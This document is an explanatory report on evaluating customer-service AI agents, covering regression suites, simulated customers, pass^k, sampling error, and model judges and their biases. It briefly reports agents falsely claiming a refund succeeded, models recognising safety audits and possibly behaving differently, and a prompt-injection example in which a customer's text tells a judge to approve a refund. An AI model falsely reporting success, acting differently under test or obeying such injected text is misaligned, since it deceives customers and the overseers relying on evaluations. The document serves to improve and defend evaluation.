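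### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic separates tasks by purpose. A capability suite contains tasks the agent cannot yet do well, so its pass rate starts low. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already does, so its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop means something broke. Tasks move from the capability suite to the regression suite once the agent handles them reliably. In the shop, for example, exchanges that involve two orders might start in the capability suite.

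A regression suite can catch changes that improve one task but harm another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested several prompts on two small, old models. Stricter instructions about the output format improved data extraction in both. But with generic rules added to the prompt, one model passed 9 of 30 cases that required answering from documents with citations, down from 26. That is a larger drop than most engineers would have predicted, though current models may react less strongly.

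New regression tasks mostly come from production. Suppose a customer gives two order numbers and the agent refunds the wrong order. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* recommends saving the trace, giving the failure a specific label, grouping it with similar cases and turning one representative case into a test, since adding every bad trace would fill the suite with near-duplicates. Engineers recreate the database as it was before the conversation and write down the correct outcome. They then run the current agent on the case, because replaying the old trace would only repeat the old mistake. The test should fail on the faulty version and pass after the fix. If the same kind of failure returns later, the test was too narrow.

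The guide also advises blocking a release when a regression test fails, but that rule needs to allow for occasional failures. If an agent passes each of 100 independent tasks 99% of the time, it passes all 100 in 37% of runs, so requiring a perfect score would block most releases even if nothing had changed. Rerunning a failed task several times shows whether its success rate has dropped.

### Simulated customers

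Replaying an old conversation is not a reliable way to test a new agent, because the customer's recorded replies may not fit what the new agent writes. For example, the recorded customer may answer "yes, that one" when the new agent has just asked for an email address. Luo and Gao describe Meta's solution, a language model that plays the customer and adapts its replies to the agent's messages.

The system first extracts all of the customer's intents and answers from the original conversation. The simulator must express every intent, one at a time, and add none. It answers a question only if the answer is in the extracted information or in a profile that supplies details such as login data. It keeps the original wording where that still fits and ends the conversation once it has covered every intent. It sees only what a customer would see, so it cannot react to the agent's tool results.

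It is more important for a simulated customer to follow its instructions than to sound natural. If it forgets to ask for the refund, or invents a second complaint, the agent's score changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. *SEATauBench* (2026), a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, labels simulator errors that wrongly helped the agent separately from those that hindered it. One such error is supplying a postcode that was not in the instructions.

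Meta requires checks on the simulator before using it to judge an agent. Reviewers check that it keeps to the original intents, stays in character and writes comprehensible messages. Engineers also run it repeatedly against an unchanged agent, whose measured success rate should barely change. Luo and Gao do not claim that a simulator that passes these checks behaves like a real customer.

Experiments with people suggest that many simulators do not. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher score, up to 77.8%. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, differed from people in several ways:

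| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite phrases | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once, so the agent didn't have to ask for them. More capable models were not reliably more realistic simulators. In a small trial, describing human behaviour in the prompt brought some of the simulator's habits closer to people's but lowered its overall similarity score.

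Simulated customers can also understate an agent's success on some tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 retail tasks by how often an agent had succeeded with a simulated customer, then gave them to people in four countries. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. Part of that gain is probably chance, since tasks picked for five straight failures tend to go better on any later attempt. Chance is less likely to explain the fall on moderately hard tasks, from 60% with simulated customers to 39.0% with people.

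An average can also hide which customers have trouble. In the same study, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's results also matched those of the second group less closely.

The choice of simulator also affects the score. With the same agent, Seshadri and colleagues measured 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The shop should therefore use one simulator for both versions of its agent, which cancels some of the bias but not all of it. If the new version is better at drawing details out of vague customers, a simulator that gives every detail unprompted will not reveal the improvement. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people repeat a small part of the suite to check whether the same version still scores higher.

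### Repeated trials: pass@k and pass^k

Engineers summarise several trials of the same task in one of two ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

At a 90% success rate per trial, pass@5 is 99.999% and pass^5 is 59%. Pass@k is useful when a check can identify the successful attempt, as when a coding agent writes five patches and tests show which one works. The shop can't issue a refund five times and then choose the best attempt, so pass^k is more relevant.

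To calculate pass^5 for a whole suite, engineers calculate it for each task and then average the results. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 90%, and its pass^5 is (1 + 0.8^5) / 2, or 66%. Raising the average success rate to the fifth power would give 59%. That method underestimates pass^5 whenever success rates differ between tasks.

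The difference can be much larger. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind tau2-bench, released a harder test in which agents must search a knowledge base. The best model passed 25.5% of tasks on the first try and 9.3% on all four tries. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed only about 0.4% on all four. The model must have passed a small group of tasks fairly reliably and the others rarely.

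Each of the shop's customers has only one conversation about a given problem, so the average success rate determines how many customers the agent fails. Pass^k adds information about how the failures are distributed across requests. If all requests were equally difficult, pass^k would be 59%, so a figure of 66% suggests that some kinds of request account for most of the failures.

### Sampling error

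Suppose the shop runs 100 tasks once each and the agent passes 90. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The agent's true success rate could plausibly be about 6 points higher or lower than the measured rate. With 30 tasks, the standard error would be 5.5 points. A 30-task suite can be enough early on, when a single change may fix a third of all failures, but it is too imprecise for tuning a mature agent.

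Now suppose a new version passes 94 of the same 100 tasks. If the engineers treated the two scores as unrelated samples, the standard error of the four-point difference would be 3.8 points. A paired comparison looks at each task's result under both versions:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 89 | 1 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 5 |

The 94 tasks with the same result under both versions no longer add noise, so the standard error falls to 2.4 points. The evidence is still weak because only six results changed. If the versions were equally good, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly 22% of the time. If all six had favoured the new version, the figure would be 3%. Pairing also gives the engineers a short list of traces to read, starting with the task the new version broke.

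These calculations assume that the results are independent, but trials of the same task are not, because some tasks are consistently harder than others. In the suite where half the tasks always succeed and half succeed 80% of the time, running five trials per task would reduce the standard error from 3 points to 1.6. Treating the 500 runs as 500 separate tasks would understate the error at 1.3 points. Even unlimited trials could not reduce it below 1 point, because the 100 tasks are only a sample of what customers ask.

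Similar tasks cause the same problem. Suppose the suite consists of 20 production failures, each rewritten in five ways. If the five variants of each failure always passed or failed together, the suite would contain only 20 independent results and the standard error would be 6.7 points. In practice it would be between 3 and 6.7 points. Clustering corrects for this by calculating the standard error from the differences between the groups' averages. A fault in the test environment, such as too little memory, can also make unrelated tasks fail together. When the score of a large suite falls from 100% to 50% overnight, as Criteo's engineers feared, the cause is almost certainly a change in the model, the tools or the test data, because sampling error is far too small to explain the drop.

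### The gap between tests and real use

A precise score can still measure something that customers care little about. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The 70.6% figure does not show that the check was usually wrong, because participants could not see the database and some may have believed an agent that falsely reported success. The 33% figure is harder to dismiss, though an agent that correctly refuses a request can also leave a customer dissatisfied. Only experiments on live users can show whether a better score in the suite helps customers.

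Recent benchmarks are designed to include more of what makes real conversations difficult. *τ-Emotion-Bench* adds customers with a range of emotions. *τ-Voice* moves customer-service tasks to spoken conversations. With background noise and varied accents, agents kept only 30–45% of their text capability, so testing an agent only in text could overstate how well it will perform on the telephone.

Models can also recognise a test, and may then behave differently. Most of the evidence comes from safety audits, in which one model simulates a user and an environment to see whether another model will misbehave. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models a transcript of an audit next to one from real use and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the audit would be picked half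 the time. It was picked 10% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, the simulator drafts several versions of each message, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the most realistic one goes into the conversation. This raised the three figures to 26%, 7% and 6%, but it also made the audits drift from the scenarios they were meant to test.

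The second remedy is to run the model in the harness it would have in real use, such as a commercial coding agent. On coding tasks, this raised the figure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. It is unclear how much any of this affects routine refund requests. Still, the shop can run its tests with the prompt and tool descriptions from its production harness, and fill the test database with realistic records instead of placeholders such as order number 12345 for a customer called Test.

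## How a model is set up as a grader

The shop needs a judge for criteria that code cannot easily check, such as whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity. The judge is usually a general-purpose language model, and its only information about the case is what its prompt contains. Engineers therefore have to decide what information to put in the prompt, which criterion the judge should apply and what form its answer should take.

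### From trace to verdict

The cheapest judge reads only the agent's last message, so it can't catch a false report of a refund. A judge that reads the whole trace can compare that message with the payment system's reply, but it costs more. In *MCAIR* (2026), a study of unfaithful agents, moving from the final answer to the full trace raised GPT-4o-mini's average use from 1,160 to 4,960 tokens (word fragments) per run.

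Longer input can also make the verdicts worse. hamel.dev recommends giving each judge only the parts of the trace it needs, and testing the choice by removing one part at a time and comparing the verdicts with human labels. For the identity check, the judge needs the conversation, the order record and the point at which the agent requested the refund. A judge of tone needs only the messages. Engineers can add a reference answer in offline tests, but on live traffic the judge has to work from the shop's policy.

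A rubric for the identity check could look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the customer prove their identity before the agent requested a refund? |
| Not applicable | The trace contains no refund request |
| Pass | Before the refund request, the customer supplied the order number and the email address on the order, whether or not the agent asked for them |
| Fail | Either detail is missing, differs from the order record or came after the refund request |
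| Fail | The agent revealed a detail and the customer only agreed with it |
| Ignore | Tone, length and whether the customer deserved the refund |
| Answer | Quote the messages that decide the question, explain in one or two sentences, then write PASS, FAIL or N/A |

Most of this wording covers cases that a shorter rubric would leave open. If the rubric said only that the agent must verify the customer, and the agent read out the email address and the customer answered "yes", one judge might count the customer as verified and another might not. The "not applicable" option keeps questions about opening hours out of the pass rate.

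The rubric puts the explanation before the verdict because a language model writes its output in order, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot affect it. Ahlqvist and colleagues instead used a judge prompt that puts the score first, followed by a short note and up to five exact quotations with their message numbers. The order matters less for models that reason before they answer. Quotations are useful in either case because code can check that the quoted words occur in the trace.

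A fixed output format lets code read the verdict, but simple mix-ups can still corrupt the results. Nubank's judges return 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, while some of Meta's return Y when the agent did well, so Meta reverses those verdicts before counting defects. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges, describes a run in which an agent never created the required file. The judge's reasoning correctly identified the failure, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The shop should count an unreadable answer as missing and have someone occasionally compare the reasoning with the recorded verdict.

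### Pairs, scales and separate calls

A judge can score one conversation at a time or pick the better of two. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on assessing language models, cites earlier work in which comparisons were usually more reliable than separate scores. However, the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of agent versions. Two versions need one comparison per task, and ten need 45.

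Comparisons can also produce a clear winner when there is hardly any difference between the answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls this the "pairwise–pointwise gap": the judge firmly prefers one answer but gives both nearly the same score when it grades them separately. Irrelevant features can then change the result. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that judges like but that do not improve an answer. About 35% of comparisons flipped, compared with 9% of separate scores.

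For most criteria, separate scores suit the shop better than comparisons. A comparison produces a winner even if both versions of the shop's agent skip the identity check. On live traffic, each customer talks to only one version, so there is no matching pair to compare. Comparisons make more sense for qualities without a fixed standard, such as how well an apology reads.

The reasons to prefer pass/fail labels to scales apply to model graders as well as to people. If a team wants a scale, a short one seems safer. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numerical scales and found that models agreed with people most on 0–5 and least on 0–10. People agreed well with one another, as models did with one another, which suggests that the two groups use the numbers differently. This is evidence against long scales, but it doesn't show that pass/fail is better than 0–5.

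To combine several pass/fail verdicts into one number, hamel.dev suggests reporting the share of conversations that pass every check, with a separate figure for the checks that should block a release. But false alarms add up. If five judges each pass 95% of good conversations and their errors are unrelated, only 77% of good conversations pass all five.

A model can score every criterion in one call or each criterion in a separate call. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested both arrangements on 65 transcripts of safety audits, which one of the researchers had rated from 1 to 10 for how openly the tested model voiced suspicion that it was in a test. The judge scored this criterion, with the same wording, both in a call that covered about forty criteria and in a call of its own.

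| Claude Opus 5 as judge | About forty criteria per call | One criterion per call |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the human ratings | 0.763 | 0.815 |
| Average error, in points | 1.97 | 1.60 |
| Average bias, in points | −1.02 | −0.15 |

When the judge scored forty criteria in one call, it rated the transcripts about a point too low on average. Scoring each criterion in a separate call removed most of that bias. The choice of model had a much larger effect. GPT-5.4's correlation was only 0.247 even with one criterion per call.

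The test has weaknesses. It covers one criterion and one human rater, who could see the judges' scores and explanations, but not their names, while rating. It also includes only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged. Combining five criteria in one judge would probably do less harm than combining forty. Still, according to hamel.dev, the most common mistake teams make is asking one judge to catch too many kinds of error. When a narrow check fails, the team can also see what to fix.

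Grading each criterion in a separate call costs more because the model has to process the transcript each time. Ahlqvist and colleagues reduced the cost by putting the transcript at the start of the prompt and the criterion at the end, so the provider could reuse its processing of the transcript across calls.

### Meta's graph of narrow judges

When an agent gives a customer a bad answer, the company that runs it needs to know whether the agent made a mistake or lacked the information it needed. Meta can fix the agent's mistakes, but only the business that uses the agent can supply missing data. Luo and Gao describe a system that tells the two problems apart by combining the verdicts of many narrow judges.

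Each judge answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent invented a fact or followed the business's procedure, and gives its reasoning. The judges run in parallel and take their facts from a single versioned store of each business's catalogue, common questions and procedures, so two judges can't disagree only because one had an old price list. Some questions need to be split into steps. For example, the judge for missing data first lists everything the customer asked for, then checks each request separately.

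A separate set of Boolean rules (AND, OR and NOT), called the aggregation graph, combines the verdicts. It first checks whether the customer's request was clear, whether the agent understood it and whether the agent handled any spam properly. For valid conversations, it then uses three groups of verdicts, on mistakes by the agent, missing or contradictory business data, and whether the agent finished the task or handed it over well. Precedence rules settle any overlaps.

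Each conversation ends in one of seven states: full resolution, partial resolution, an invalid conversation handled well, an unfinished conversation handled well, an agent fault only, a data gap only, or both. Suppose a customer asks the shop whether a lamp takes a certain bulb. A simplified version of Meta's graph would sort the possible answers like this:

| Shop's catalogue | Agent's answer | End state |
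|---|---|---|
| Lists the bulb | Correct | Full resolution |
| Lists the bulb | Wrong | Agent fault only |
| Has no entry | Admits it has no information | Data gap only |
| Has no entry | Makes something up | Both |

Meta reports two main figures, the share of conversations without an agent fault and the share without a data gap. An overall failure rate would combine the second and third rows, although the shop should fix an agent fault by correcting the agent and a data gap by completing its catalogue.

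The graph's rules affect these figures as much as the judges do. The graph records an agent fault if any judge in the agent group gives a positive verdict. If eight such judges each independently raised a false alarm in 3% of good conversations, the graph would wrongly record a fault in 22% of those conversations. This may partly explain why J for agent faults was about zero in Meta's first audit, even though the figures for each component looked acceptable. Editing a rule can also change the failure rate for the same conversations, so a team has to record the graph's version with every result.

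For data gaps, the system's J rose from 0.299 to 0.686 over the same audits, while the human review process scored 0.553. Luo and Gao suggest that machines may be well suited to checking conversations systematically against stored business data. They give no margins of error for the difference, and human review still did better on agent faults.

### How Nubank built its judges

Gupta and colleagues set out to build five judges for Nubank's card-delivery agent. For each judge, three operations analysts labelled between 90 and 888 examples as pass or fail and wrote down their reasons, and the majority verdict became the label. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a few hundred good labels are enough to produce a working judge.

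An engineer wrote a short starter prompt for each judge, and a program called GEPA then improved it. In each round, GPT-4.1-mini judges some labelled examples with the current prompt. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, reads the mistakes along with the analysts' reasons and proposes a revised prompt. GEPA tests the candidates and keeps several with different strengths, so that an early favourite does not crowd out the rest. This went on for about 500 rounds. The team used 70% of the labels for this process and kept 30% for the final test, which gave these accuracies for four of the judges:

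| What the judge checks | Labels | Always guessing the commoner class | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in reissuing a card | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Collecting the delivery address | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Checking the delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

For the delivery address, the hand-written prompt did worse than always guessing the more common class. The prompt was about 12 lines long and left out some important cases. The judge therefore marked conversations as failures because the agent had not collected a full address, even when the customer only wanted to track a card or had confirmed the address on file.

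The optimised prompt is about 80 lines long and sets out four questions for the grader. Does the customer need a new card? Is the bank sending a physical card? Is it going to the address on file? If not, did the agent ask for every part of the new address and at least one extra detail, such as an apartment number? An engineer could have written these rules by hand, but only after reading the conversations that the grader misjudged with the first prompt.

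The improvement on this judge is uncertain because the final test used only 27 of the 90 labelled examples. The optimised prompt got 24 right, and always guessing the more common class would have got 21. Nubank reports a margin of error of zero for the 88.9% accuracy, but this only measures how much the result changed when the team repeated the test on the same examples. With a test this small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 96%. hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 labels per judge, with at least 30 passes and 30 failures in the final test.

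The 15-point gain for delivery data is more reliable because that test had about 245 examples, but the judge is still wrong in more than a quarter of cases. If it is equally accurate on passes and failures, its J is 0.46, so less than half of any real improvement in the agent would show up in its scores.

Optimisation also made different models agree more. Gupta and colleagues ran the card-reissue judge on seven OpenAI models and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. With optimisation, kappa rose from 0 to 0.745 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and reached 0.950 between GPT-5 and o3. Gupta and colleagues attribute the starting value of 0 to GPT-4.1-mini giving every example the same verdict, but such a judge would be right only about half the time, and the accuracy table lists 77.8% for the same model and prompt. Because this discrepancy makes the starting value hard to interpret,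 the high agreement after optimisation is more informative than the size of the rise.

Models that agree can still be wrong, and the optimised judge disagreed with the analysts on 18% of examples. An optimiser also fits the prompt to any wrong labels it is given. hamel.dev therefore advises reading some disagreements by hand first, because the cause may be a bad label or a missing document, and rewording the prompt can't fix either.

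### Panels of judges

Asking several models and taking a vote seems an obvious way to cancel out errors. It works well only if the models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 labelled items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of any two. With k judges and an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

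Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes at nine times the price of one judge. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. No way of counting votes could have corrected those 51 items.

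A second judge may still be worth having. When Ahlqvist and colleagues averaged the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average error was 1.45 points, compared with 1.60 for Opus 5 alone and 1.52 for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. The rank correlation was no higher than that of Opus 5 alone. The second model also provided a score when the first refused to grade a transcript. Such refusals happen with safety audits but should be rare with transcripts about broken lamps.

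### Small models trained to judge

A company that grades every conversation may prefer a small model built for grading. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes two such judges, which return a decision in a single pass through the network instead of generating an answer piece by piece. The smaller one has 4 billion parameters and took 42 minutes to train. On one graphics processor (GPU), it graded a session in 176 milliseconds, while a leading general-purpose model took 1.77 seconds and cost about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, the small judge's computing cost would be about 10 cents per 1,000 sessions.

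The main expense of using a model as a judge is people's time. When a refund policy changes, a team can update a general-purpose judge by editing its prompt, but then has to retest it. A trained judge may need new labels and more training. If a judge gives only a decision, reviewers who disagree with it have no reasoning to inspect.

Small judges can be accurate enough for some uses. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trained a fact-checking model using eight judges of 400 million parameters each to score its outputs, in place of one judge of 32 billion. This cut each training run from 240 GPU-hours to 48, and the fact-checker's average score fell only from 86.3 to 85.8. The eight judges took another 24 GPU-hours to train, but they only had to be trained once.

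However, results vary by dataset. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial classifier from the company TypeSafe, on four benchmarks of unsafe agent behaviour. Jev's average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale up to 100, was 77.8. The best general-purpose model, GLM-5.2, averaged 74.1 but scored higher than Jev on two of the four benchmarks. The shop would therefore have to try both kinds of judge on its own labels.

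### Judges that gather evidence

All of these judges rely on the text they are given. If the trace lacks the payment record, none of them can tell whether the refund exists. An agent-as-a-judge can look for missing evidence before it decides, for example by querying a database, opening a file or running a program. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) summarises the first such system, which Zhuge and colleagues built in 2024. The system agreed with human experts about 90% of the time, against about 70% for a simple judge, and cut evaluation time from 86 hours to two.

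Shi and colleagues ran a broader test with 516 agent runs, in which agents had searched the web, changed files and databases, or edited office documents. For the last two kinds of task, they recreated the system as the agent had left it, so that the judge could inspect it. Access to tools raised the average F1 score of GPT-5-mini as a judge from 59.0 to 72.4, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored 75.1 without tools, so a stronger judge can make up for much of the missing evidence. All three models are now old.

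The averages don't show that DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools passed 57% of the failed runs on database tasks, a weakness that matters to the shop. Its F1 score on those tasks was a respectable 72.7, but its J was only 0.37, though that was about twice its J without tools.

Access to evidence helps only if the judge interprets it correctly. When DeepSeek-V3.2 misjudged file tasks, it had misread a tool's output in about 56% of cases and drawn the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in about 37%. In one case, the task was to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, and the agent had left one copy of each outside. The judge found those copies and recognized that the instruction covered them, but passed the run anyway on the grounds that the agent's interpretation was defensible. Allowing more tool calls improved the verdicts, but more reasoning did not reliably improve them. GPT-5-mini's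 score fell from 76.0 at medium reasoning effort to 73.8 at high effort.

Tools add little when the judge already has everything it needs. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on benchmarks where they pick the better of two fixed answers, and found no consistent advantage for those that used tools or several cooperating models. On JudgeBench, one of these benchmarks, the best judge of that kind scored 66.7%, and a small judge trained to reason without tools scored 67.7%.

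For the broken lamp, the shop can get most of the benefit of giving the judge tools by having code look up the refund and add the record to the judge's prompt. This is cheaper and works the same way every time. A judge with tools is more useful when nobody can specify the relevant records in advance, for example when a customer disputes three orders and mentions a staff member's promise.

Tools also create a security risk, because the judge reads text written by strangers. You et al. warn of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in such text change what a model does. A customer could include a line telling the judge to approve another refund. If the judge can only read a copy of the payment database, the worst result is a wrong verdict.

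## Biases of model graders

A model grader is biased if its verdict changes with something irrelevant to quality, such as which of two answers it reads first. Random errors mostly average out over many runs because they push verdicts in both directions. Because a bias pushes verdicts in one direction, a larger sample makes the result more precise without correcting it.

Evaluators measure a bias by changing only the irrelevant feature. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its judge prefers replies with bullet points. It takes 100 replies, writes each one both as a list and as plain sentences with the same content, and has the judge compare the two versions. If the judge picks the list 60 times and the sentences 20 times, with 20 ties, the bias is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, on a scale from −1 to 1. With a pass/fail judge, the shop grades the two versions separately and counts the verdicts that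 change. It should also grade some unchanged conversations twice, because a judge that gives different verdicts on 5% of identical inputs will show some changes even if the edit has no effect.

A bias does most harm when two versions of an agent differ in the feature that biases the grader. For example, if a grader gives longer replies higher scores and the new version writes replies twice as long, its scores will rise even if the replies are no better. The comparison stays roughly fair when both versions write equally long replies, because the bias raises both scores by a similar amount.

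### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

Model judges became popular after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in 2023. It contains open-ended questions and pairs of chatbot answers that people have compared. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 agreed with people on 80–85% of the comparisons, and people agreed with one another on 81–82%. The 2023 paper also reported three biases in model judges: towards answers in a certain position, longer answers (verbosity bias) and the judge's own answers (self-enhancement, now usually called self-preference).

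The 80% figure depends on how evaluators treat ties, because it describes agreement only on pairs where people saw a difference. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, followed Zheng's convention of leaving out comparisons that people called a tie, and their 21 judges agreed with people 79–85% of the time. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, counted a tie as a third possible answer. About a quarter of the human verdicts in that sample were ties, and five judges with a plain prompt matched people on only 58–66% of comparisons.

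### Position

Norman and colleagues showed model graders each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it was 0.125, so one position won about 62% of the time.

Soumik, however, found hardly any position bias in the same Gemini 2.5 Flash, at most 0.04. That test used two identical answers, which a judge can simply call a tie, so it can miss a bias that appears with real answers. When Flash judged each pair of real answers from MT-Bench once, it called 4% of the pairs ties. The share rose to 13% when Soumik presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie wherever the verdicts differed.

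Asking a model grader the same question repeatedly can fail to reveal position bias. In Norman's study, Flash's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.988 out of 1, because it favoured the same position every time.

The best recent judges are much less affected by the order of the answers. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, swapping the order changed about 2% of verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 38% of those from GPT-4o-mini.

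Some judges change their verdict so often that chance cannot explain it. Suppose a judge picks the answer it considers better with probability p, independently each time. It names different winners in the two orders with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is never more than 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four older families of open models and found that Gemma 2 named different winners in 78.8% of pairs. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, the figure is q² + (1 − q)². A q of about 0.88 gives 78.8%, so Gemma 2 behaved like a judge that takes the first answer nearly nine times in ten.

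The shop avoids this problem where it grades each conversation separately, since there is no second answer to compare.

### Length

Norman and Soumik again seem to disagree about length. Norman and colleagues took 2,391 MT-Bench pairs and correlated the difference in length between the two answers with each judge's verdict. None of the 21 judges had a correlation above 0.011, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

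Soumik had a model expand 50 short answers, from 64 words on average to 178, without adding facts. In 16 cases the model's version was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored every pair by actual length. A separate test compared 25 thorough answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer (−1 to 1) | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
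|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges detected missing content, but Llama and the two Gemini models also favored longer answers when the extra length added nothing. Soumik concludes that the direction of the bias depends on the model family, but the evidence that Claude favors short answers is weak because −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50.

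Norman's and Soumik's results probably differ partly because they used different answer pairs. MT-Bench answers come from different models and differ in accuracy, detail and much else, so length rarely decides the verdict. Soumik's pairs have nearly the same content, which leaves length as one of the few differences. The prompts also differed. Norman and colleagues suppressed the models' built-in reasoning, while Soumik asked for reasons. GPT-4o's length preference rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when a prompt required step-by-step analysis. The choice of judges doesn't explain the disagreement, since all five of Soumik's were among Norman's 21.

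Norman's correlations are also suspiciously small. Even if length had no effect, chance would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 with 2,391 pairs (1/√2,391), yet all 21 are about half that or less. The analysis may have failed to reverse the sign of the length difference when two answers swapped places. Preferences for the longer answer would then cancel out across the two orders, and any judge's correlation would be close to zero. This is only a guess, but either way Soumik's direct test is better evidence about close calls. Norman and colleagues also warn against assuming that the result holds for other prompts and tasks.

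Newer judges still rank long answers higher. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 questions from doctors and rank one another's answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for the model that wrote it. Long answers may deserve some of this advantage, since a longer medical answer can be more complete. But Ansari and colleagues also cite a result from Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers still scored highly when attached to unrelated questions, which is harder to defend.

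### Formatting

The largest bias in Soumik's tests was towards formatting. The judges compared answers with headings, bullet points and bold type against plain prose with the same content, seeing each pair in both orders. The preference for formatting was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. To check, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. They agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce. Four of the five model judges chose formatting 73–97% of the time. Two readers are too few to establish what people want, but the model judges favored formatting much more consistently than these two did.

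The preference for formatting also depends on the subject. Claude chose the formatted version of every maths and factual answer but had no net preference in creative writing. The shop's messages are short and conversational, so its judge may have a different preference. If a new version of the agent starts sending lists and scores higher for clarity, the shop should test whether its judge favours lists before trusting the score.

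### Self-preference

A judge that picks its own answer may be right. In a study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the whole panel also ranked them first on average. Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers came last overall, still ranked its own above 18.8% of the others. How often a judge prefers its own answers, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about its bias without a separate measure of the answers' quality.

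Ansari and colleagues measured how much models favour their own answers by comparing each model's rankings with those of the other judges. Every model ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. The bias is the average rank the seven other models gave an answer, minus the rank its own model gave it. For example, if the others rank an answer fifth on average and its own model ranks it third, the bias is two places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, 0.32. Ranking without a rubric made almost no difference.

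This design keeps the answer constant, but it can't show which judge is right, and doctors had not finished checking the rankings. It also counts shared mistakes as self-preference. A model that has learned a wrong dose will write that dose and then mark it correct, but it might be just as likely to mark it correct in another model's answer.

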